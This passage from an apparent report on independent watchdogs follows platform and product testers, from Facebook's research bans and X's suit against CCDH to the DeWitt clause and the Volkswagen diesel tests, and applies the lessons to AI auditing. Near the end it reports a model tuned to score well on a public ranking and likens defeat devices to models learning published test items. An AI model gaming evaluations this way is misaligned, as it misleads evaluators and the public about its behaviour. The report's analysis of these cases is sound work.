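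Facebook soon clarified that the team had violated privacy terms Facebook wrote in response to the order, not the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. The FTC still objected to how Facebook had used the order. Levine (2021), the agency's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped Facebook wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

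Facebook's complaint about consent was also weak. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that researcher Damon McCoy said the "users" were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public. Ingram (2021) reports in *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* that the team said it took precautions against collecting volunteers' names, ID numbers and lists of friends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and supported the team's account.

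The data set that Facebook offered instead covered only ads that Facebook had classified as political, so nobody could use it to answer one of the team's main questions: which political ads had Facebook missed?

Levine's letter didn't restore the accounts. He wrote that it wasn't the FTC's role to settle disputes between Facebook and outsiders, so the researchers' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute had to ask Facebook to relent. The extension still worked in volunteers' browsers, but the team had lost the accounts that gave it access to Facebook's other research tools.

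AlgorithmWatch was studying Instagram, which Facebook also owned. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that sent AlgorithmWatch the posts in their feeds, so that it could work out which ones Instagram put first. The results suggested that Instagram encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both claims. AlgorithmWatch reports that the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used the same data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds. The volunteers weren't a random sample of Instagram users, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it couldn't audit the algorithm precisely.

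In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. It also said the project broke EU data protection law, because volunteers' feeds included pictures from people who hadn't agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" unless the group resolved the problem. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it hadn't threatened to sue.

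AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted other people's data as soon as it arrived. This is a weaker answer than McCoy's, because the data belonged to ordinary Instagram users and did reach the server. EU law can allow this kind of processing for research, but no court or regulator decided whether it did here. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data, saying that a group of its size couldn't risk going to court against a company valued at a trillion dollars. Only its media partners kept anonymised copies. AlgorithmWatch kept operating and later ran its study of chatbots and the German state elections.

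### Data tools that the companies withdrew

CrowdTangle was a tool that showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts received on Facebook and Instagram, almost in real time. Facebook bought it in 2016 and offered it free to newsrooms and researchers. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a reporter at *The New York Times*, used it to publish a daily list of the link posts that got the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators were often at the top. Facebook objected that reactions don't show how many people saw a post. That was a fair criticism, but Facebook didn't give CrowdTangle's users the viewing figures it had.

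Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool to new users in January 2022. The company, by then called Meta, shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* describes the earlier cutbacks and the end of the NYU and Instagram projects as part of a pattern in which Facebook acted against monitors once they began to reveal unwelcome information.

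Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was better and would help the company comply with new laws. The library includes view counts, but researchers have to apply for access, and Meta limited it to academics and nonprofits, which excluded most newsrooms. A journalist who had used CrowdTangle to follow a rumour on the day it spread could no longer do so.

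Twitter kept its API, the tool researchers used to collect tweets, but made it unaffordable for most of them. Before 2023, approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, about three months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access. It went on to charge $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and, a little later, $5,000 a month for a million. Packages for larger users reportedly started at $42,000 a month, so one month could cost more than a year of the quarterly AI tests described earlier.

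Musk said scammers running automated accounts were abusing the free service. Charging for access may deter scammers, but Twitter had vetted academics individually, so his explanation doesn't account well for ending their free access too. At Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers in September 2023. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. People who had lost access were probably more likely to answer, so these figures don't show what share of Twitter research stopped.

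### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with branches in London and Washington, measures harmful content and campaigns against it. It collected tweets with SNScrape, a scraping program that used Twitter's search function. According to X (Twitter's name since July 2023), CCDH also borrowed a login from the European Climate Foundation to search Twitter data held by Brandwatch, a firm that sells social media analysis.

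CCDH used these sources in three publications that X later complained about. In 2021 it reported that twelve people were responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media. In November 2022 it disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on Twitter had fallen. In February 2023 it estimated that ten accounts Twitter had banned and then restored would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

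X sued CCDH in July 2023. It said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work, and claimed to have lost at least tens of millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in March 2024. He wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

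X's lawyers had told Breyer that the case was about data security. He didn't accept this, because the complaint dealt at length with what CCDH had published. The lawyers also conceded that X hadn't claimed any losses from the scraping alone. As in the Food Lion case, X was therefore seeking money for damage to its reputation, though it hadn't brought a defamation claim.

Breyer also held that a company can recover losses from a broken contract only if those losses were foreseeable when the contract was made. When CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, it could hardly have foreseen that Musk would buy the company and restore tens of thousands of banned accounts, or that advertisers would react to a report about those accounts.

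Fortune (2024) reports that Breyer refused to let X amend its complaint to include money it had spent in response to the scraping. He thought any such spending was to protect X's image rather than its platform. Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group* quotes part of this finding.

The ruling gives monitors less protection than Judge Breyer's language suggests. He decided the contract claim on damages alone, so he didn't rule on whether CCDH had broken the ban on scraping or whether the ban was valid. He also noted that the law doesn't stop big companies from suing small nonprofits if they have a proper case.

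X has since changed its terms in ways that could help it in a similar case. Since November 2024, anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes X $15,000 per million. If a court enforced this, X wouldn't have to prove what it had lost. The terms also send most disputes to courts in Texas. Breyer had used a California law against suits that punish speech to dismiss three of X's four claims, but federal courts in Texas don't apply the Texas equivalent. Few small monitors collect a million posts in a day, but an AI company could write a similar clause with a much lower threshold.

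X appealed, and civil liberties groups supported CCDH in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). The appeals judges appeared sceptical of X's argument when they heard the case in autumn 2026, and one doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The judges don't seem to have ruled by early December, more than three years after X sued.

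In another scraping case, a different judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) describes. But a company can also sue abroad, as X did when it brought a defamation case in Ireland against Media Matters, which had reported that X placed major brands' ads next to neo-Nazi posts. Varona's *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (2025) reports that an American judge blocked the Irish case, but an appeals court lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it.

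The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is still publishing, but its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, a Briton living in the United States, faces possible deportation. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on him and four other Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Ahmed sued to prevent his detention and deportation. In September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, but wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", according to CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026). CCDH asked her to extend the order protecting him in the meantime.

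### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied how people misuse online platforms. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and others in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. The platforms removed 13% of the web addresses the partnership reported, labelled about 21%, and took no action on roughly two-thirds.

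Critics said the partnership had helped the government censor conservatives, because officials could also refer posts to it. In 2023 a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed Stanford's records, and two activists sued the researchers in Louisiana. The researchers replied that the companies had made their own decisions. That is consistent with the number of reported posts the companies left alone, though a critic could answer that 13% is still a lot of speech to remove.

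The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, stepped down in late 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford hadn't renewed the contract of the observatory's research director, Renée DiResta, that other staff were leaving, and that the university had spent millions of dollars on legal fees. The observatory stopped its election work.

Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out, the observatory was looking for new money, and its work on child safety would continue under new leadership. It also said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research. Outside pressure and expiring grants could both have played a part, since funders may hesitate to support a project that is likely to be subpoenaed.

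Less than two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court threw out a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and several social media users had accused the federal government of pressuring platforms to remove posts. The Court held that they hadn't shown that the government's actions had harmed them. The decision came too late to save the election team, and it didn't end the separate suit against the researchers.

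As this history shows, a watchdog that publishes its findings is harder to accuse of censorship than one that privately asks a company to block something. AI companies' disclosure rules push watchdogs to report privately first, so a watchdog that follows those rules should keep a record of what it asked for and publish it afterwards.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission decides which services count as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children. The rules depend on whether the data is already public.

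| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and the number of reactions to them | Data on what a platform recommended, or the results of its own experiments |
| Who may ask | Researchers, including those at nonprofits, who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free |
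| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Available since | August 2023 | October 2025 |

Requests for non-public data usually go to Ireland's regulator, because Meta, TikTok, X and Google have their EU bases there. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives an opinion, but the Irish regulator makes the decision and has up to 80 working days to do so. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, because it doesn't have the data or because handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The platform must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

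This procedure prevents a platform from simply turning down its critics, but it is slow. A team that applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, not counting any dispute over trade secrets. Even a successful early applicant would have had little time to analyse the data and publish by the end of 2026.

The public-data rule is older and has produced more disputes. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, got a court order requiring X to give it access to public data about that month's German election. X contested the order, and the election passed before the group could monitor it as planned. A year later a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give the group data about Hungary's April 2026 election. A right to data is much less useful to an election monitor that has to sue to exercise it, although the second case suggests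 that earlier suits can make later ones easier.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. X challenged the fine in court.

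The Commission objected in particular that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and treated this ban as part of a breach of EU law. X had accused CCDH of breaking a similar ban. American judges have mostly avoided deciding whether companies may enforce such bans against researchers.

### What carries over to AI models

An AI watchdog has a big advantage over these monitors because it can create its own data. NYU's team had to wait for Facebook to show volunteers an ad, but someone testing a chatbot can ask a question a thousand times, change one word and ask again. AI companies also have more reason than Facebook had to keep access open. CrowdTangle brought Facebook bad publicity and little revenue, whereas an API is one of an AI company's main products. The company can still close one watchdog's account under its usage rules,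 but it is unlikely to shut the API to everyone.

The disadvantage is that AI answers are private. CrowdTangle's users could see which posts millions of people were reacting to, but no public feed shows what ChatGPT tells its users. A watchdog can measure how often a chatbot fails on the watchdog's own questions, but not how often people ask similar ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of test conversations about self-harm. At that rate, it would give dangerous advice in 200 conversations a week if users had 10,000 conversations about self-harm, and in 20,000 if they had a million.

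In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate was useful, but only OpenAI had the data behind it, so outsiders had to trust its definition and its method of detecting such conversations. Users of Facebook's political ad data similarly had to trust Facebook to recognise political ads.

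Grok is the exception because it answers some requests publicly on X. CCDH sampled the images Grok had posted there and estimated that it had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children. If people had made the same images in a private app, CCDH could have tested whether Grok would produce them, but could not have estimated how many it had produced.

Donated chats can partly fill this gap. WildChat collected about a million conversations by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to keep and publish their chats. A watchdog could also ask volunteers to export their ChatGPT history and send it in. This avoids the scraping that Facebook objected to, because OpenAI supplies the file.

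But a chat history can be far more revealing than a list of ads. It may contain the volunteer's medical worries, an employer's documents or complaints about a relative who never agreed to take part. Facebook's objection to AlgorithmWatch's project would apply more strongly here, so the watchdog would need to remove other people's details on the volunteer's computer before any data reached its server. People would probably also leave out their most embarrassing conversations or decline to volunteer, and those conversations may be the ones a study of self-harm advice needs most.

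Article 40 could in principle give researchers a better sample, since it covers non-public data, but it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. If a chatbot were designated, a university team could ask the regulator for anonymised statistics on how it answers questions about voting, but a lone developer like SpeechMap's could not.

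## How have independent testers of other products survived?

Social media monitors depended on data that only the platforms held. Testers of databases, security software, household goods and cars have usually had an easier start, because they could get the product and use it themselves. But the makers found other ways to resist, and some testers lasted much longer than others.

| Tester | How it got the product | Who paid | How makers resisted | What became of the tester |
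|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin (databases) | Ran the software at the university | The university and research funders | A demand to fire the professor, then a ban on publishing results | The professor kept his job |
| NSS Labs (security software) | Sometimes against the maker's wishes | Investors and business customers | Lawsuits | Closed in 2020 |
| Consumer Reports (consumer goods and cars) | Bought it anonymously in shops | Readers | Lawsuits | Still testing after 90 years |
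| West Virginia University (diesel cars) | Rented or borrowed it | A nonprofit, with about $70,000 | Denial | Kept testing, but short of money |

### Oracle and the DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests of several databases with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that they had built their own database machine and wanted to measure it, but no standard benchmark existed. Oracle's product was very slow in the tests. According to DeWitt's account in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university refused. DeWitt later ran the department.

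Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its approval. Other vendors copied this "DeWitt clause". *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) reports that Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all had one in 2003. But DeWitt said in 2002 that IBM still didn't.

A ban on publishing test results lets a customer test a database privately before buying it, but the next customer has to repeat the tests. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) blames this ban, known as the DeWitt clause, for the many published comparisons that hide the products' names. Readers of these comparisons learn that one system was much faster than another, but not which one to buy.

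Vendors reasonably worry about unfair tests, because a database's speed depends heavily on its setup. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* lists data size, storage and configuration among the things that matter. But this is a better reason to make testers publish their settings than to stop them from publishing results.

The bans have weakened but not disappeared. Databricks dropped its own in November 2021, and its competitor Snowflake soon made a similar change, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database*. SingleStore and PlanetScale have also dropped theirs. But Luu writes in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* that Oracle still forbids benchmarking, and benchANT, a benchmarking company, found the clauses common among newer databases built for AI search. By 2020, the terms of Amazon's cloud business instead required customers who published benchmarks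 of its services to let Amazon publish benchmarks of theirs, whatever their own terms said, according to Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020).

Competition seems to have weakened the bans more than the law has. Databricks dropped its clause in the same month it announced a speed record, when it had an obvious interest in comparisons. That change took 39 years, and a vendor with a slow product still has good reason to keep its ban.

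### NSS Labs and the antivirus industry

NSS Labs tested security products and published comparisons. In February 2017 it was about to release a poor result for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for protecting computers against attack. CrowdStrike sued, but a judge refused to block publication. CrowdStrike said the testing was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software illegally, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

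In September 2018 NSS brought a competition lawsuit against three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS Labs (2019) said it had found evidence that vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests and were using the body's proposed testing rules to make testers who favoured their products look legitimate.

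Both disputes went against NSS. In May 2019 it settled with CrowdStrike on confidential terms, withdrew the Falcon result and apologised. It admitted that the test had been incomplete, TechTarget reports. In August a judge dismissed the competition claims, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. NSS filed a new version of the claims in October but dropped them in December, the day before its next reply was due, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec.

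The settlement left open whether a tester may get security software against the maker's wishes. It did settle whether the Falcon result was accurate, and that probably hurt NSS more, because a tester that depends on its reputation can survive an angry vendor much more easily than a retraction.

NSS had raised $27 million from investors in three rounds, SecurityWeek reports. In October 2019 a private equity firm bought it without announcing the deal. On 15 October 2020 the chief executive told staff on a conference call that the company was closing that day, and they got no severance pay, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). NSS blamed the pandemic, but former employees said the money trouble had started well before it, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*. The analyst Patrick Donegan thought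 the business model was broken and argued that trust in testing companies' proprietary methods had been falling. The lawsuits can't have helped, but nobody has shown that they caused the closure.

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, has published antivirus tests since 2004 while taking money from the vendors it tests. It charges them to take part in its main public tests and gives the results to readers free. Vendors pay because a good result helps them sell software. More than a dozen rivals take part in a typical round, so the laboratory can risk annoying one of them. But a vendor that expects to do badly can stay out, and a watchdog that studies harm can't let companies decide whether to take part.

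A vendor that supplies its own product for testing can tune it for the test. In 2015 AV-Comparatives and two other laboratories withdrew that year's awards from Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus company. Qihoo had submitted versions that relied on another company's detection engine, which was off by default in the versions most of its users had. It confirmed that it had adjusted some settings for the tests. The laboratories caught this and were willing to punish Qihoo even though it was a paying customer.

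### Consumer Reports

Consumers Union, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, publishes *Consumer Reports* and now goes by the magazine's name. It accepts no advertising. Its shoppers buy products in ordinary shops without saying who they work for, so a maker can't give them an especially good sample. They buy cars this way too, which is expensive, and in May 2025 the organisation had $2.9 million worth of test cars on its books.

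Consumer Reports tests more than 2,300 products and services a year, and readers pay for most of this work. In the year to May 2025, subscriptions and other sales brought in $208.3 million, or 85% of operating income, according to its *Financials*. Donations brought in another $32.5 million. But income from readers has fallen. Subscriptions and sales brought in $223.3 million in 2022, according to its *Financial Statements 2023*, and membership fell by about 5% in the latest year, to 4.59 million. After an operating loss of $17.5 million in 2024, Consumer Reports barely broke even in 2025. It can cover losses in bad years because it has more than $360 million in investments.

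It has also needed money for lawyers. In 1970 the magazine wrote that instruments heard through a new Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued. The engineer who ran the test said he had meant movement along the wall, but the trial judge found this "impossible to believe", according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*. Bose won $115,296, then lost it on appeal. In 1984, 14 years after the review, the Supreme Court sided with the magazine and held that appeals judges must examine for themselves whether a publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

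The fight with Suzuki cost far more. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped over too easily in an emergency swerve. Sales plummeted. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* reports that Suzuki sued for $60 million in 1996, alleging that the testers had rigged the test.

Suzuki's best evidence came from the testers' own videotapes, which Tannenbaum (2003) describes in *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews*. An employee allegedly told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Some onlookers seemed to cheer when the car tipped. Suzuki also argued that the testers had switched to a shorter course because they knew the car wouldn't tip easily on the standard one. Consumers Union replied that its article had disclosed its test methods and contained no false statements.

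That defence had worked in 2002, when a California court dismissed a light bulb distributor's complaint about another review, but it didn't end Suzuki's lawsuit. A judge dismissed the case in 2000, an appeals court revived it two years later, and the Supreme Court declined to step in in 2003. By that summer Consumers Union had spent $5 million to $6 million, more than twice AlgorithmWatch's income for 2025, and the case still hadn't gone to trial. The sides settled in July 2004. Suzuki got no money, but *Consumer Reports* agreed to publish a clarification.

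If an AI watchdog archives every transcript and internal message, a joke about breaking the chatbot could end up in court, as those videotapes did.

### The diesel tests at West Virginia University

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research nonprofit, started the project that exposed Volkswagen because it hoped to show European legislators that clean diesels were feasible. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT could make its case if diesels sold in America met them on the road.

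The International Council on Clean Transportation asked for proposals in November 2012. An engine laboratory at West Virginia University proposed a budget of $193,662 with several options and got about $69,387, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The work cost more than the grant, so the laboratory's director, Dan Carder, had to find another $20,000 or $30,000 elsewhere, according to *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (The New York Times, 2016).

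The team rented two cars and got a third from a private owner, so it didn't need any manufacturer's agreement. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. Between March and May 2013, the researchers drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with measuring equipment, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. They powered the equipment with generators from hardware shops, bolted to the backs of the cars, and once spent a night in a car park repairing the equipment.

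They also tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. There they ran their portable equipment alongside CARB's on the Passat. The two sets of readings roughly agreed, so nobody could easily blame the road results on a faulty sensor.

On the rollers, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both below the limit of about 0.04. On the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a mountain route. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published these results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* without naming the makes. They suspected a technical fault rather than fraud, and warned that three cars were too few to support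 conclusions about a whole type of vehicle.

Officials from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) heard the team present its data in San Diego in early 2014. The agency tested more Volkswagens, examined their computer systems and made the cars behave during tests as if they were on the road. Volkswagen at first denied that anything was wrong. On 3 September 2015, about 17 months after the talk, its engineers admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. Fifteen days later, CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the first questions.

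In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil cases, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. By February 2018 American authorities had extracted $25 billion in fines, penalties and compensation for 580,000 cars. Fortune (2018) reports that Volkswagen had paid no government penalties by then in Europe, where it had sold 8 million of the affected cars. In June 2018 German prosecutors fined it €1 billion.

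European researchers had measured high emissions on the road before the Americans did, but Europe had no agency that followed up as CARB did, with its own laboratory, skilled staff and the power to keep new models off the market.

The laboratory itself gained little money, though the university did invest in a new building. Its annual budget was $1.5 million in 2016, and the university paid only a fraction of that. Carder told West Virginia Public Broadcasting that projects had to cover the entire payroll, and that fame didn't help because reviewers judge a grant proposal on its idea. The laboratory went on to test five Fiat Chrysler vehicles. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that Fiat Chrysler complained about tests of two of its cars that a law firm suing the company appeared to have commissioned. A short-staffed laboratory may need such clients, but they give the manufacturer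 an easy way to attack the laboratory's results.

### How AI differs

Several things helped more than one of these four testers survive, and each works differently for AI. Four cases can't prove what makes a tester last, especially since testers that failed early may have left no record.

Consumer Reports buys cars without the maker's permission, and once it drives one away, the maker can't alter it unnoticed or tell what the testers are doing with it. CARB could investigate Volkswagen's diesels for more than a year because the cars were still on the road. Oracle could forbid DeWitt's successors to publish benchmarks, but it couldn't switch off a database already installed at a university. An AI company keeps the product on its own computers, so it can watch the tests, change the model or close the tester's account.

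A watchdog can get closer to anonymous shopping by asking volunteers to use their own accounts, as States United did. It could also send the same questions from its account and theirs, and investigate further if its account consistently got better answers. There seems to be no public case of an AI company giving a known watchdog special answers. But in April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a popular public ranking after tuning it to please human voters, and released a different version to the public. Open-weight models are the only ones a watchdog can download and keep, as a product tester can keep a car.

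**Income from users or the public.** Consumer Reports earns about $45 a year per member from subscriptions and sales. At that rate, a small watchdog that costs $300,000 a year would need about 6,600 members. Finding them could be expensive, since Consumer Reports spends $56 million a year on promotion and marketing. People subscribe to avoid wasting money on a bad washing machine, but many chatbots are free to try, so a reader saves less by choosing well.

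Some harms also fall on people other than the buyer. A Jetta drove well for its owner, but everyone nearby breathed its exhaust. Similarly, when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, it affects the election for everyone else. Testing for such harms probably needs grants or public money, which funded the diesel tests. Fees from many competing makers can also support a tester for a long time, as they have at AV-Comparatives, but only for tests the makers want.

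Publishing a test's methods lets other people find mistakes before a company's lawyers do, though it won't always keep the tester out of court, as Suzuki's case shows. Thompson and colleagues described their routes, instruments and calibration in enough detail for CARB to take the results seriously. NSS had to retract a test it admitted was incomplete.

Volkswagen could cheat partly because it knew the official test well. Its software only had to detect that the car was following the official routine, whoever was running the test. Carder and colleagues later suggested "surprise" driving cycles that regulators would change from time to time. An AI model can similarly learn a published set of questions, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

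The diesel researchers had a regulator able to act on their findings, and they could compare their figures with a legal limit of about 0.04 grams per kilometre. No law sets a maximum rate at which a chatbot may give out wrong voting information, so a watchdog that finds a rate of 12% first has to persuade people that this is too high. Buyers can sometimes do a regulator's job, as the Samurai's sales suggest, but only when they care about the result and can easily choose another product.

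The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the office concentrates on large-scale risks. The United States has no agency with comparable powers over chatbots. An AI company can fix a fault within hours of a watchdog's report, whereas Volkswagen's approved repairs reached owners over several years. The quick fix is better for users, but it may leave a regulator with nothing to examine. To do what CARB did, a regulator would need the power to make the company keep the old version and let the regulator's staff test it.
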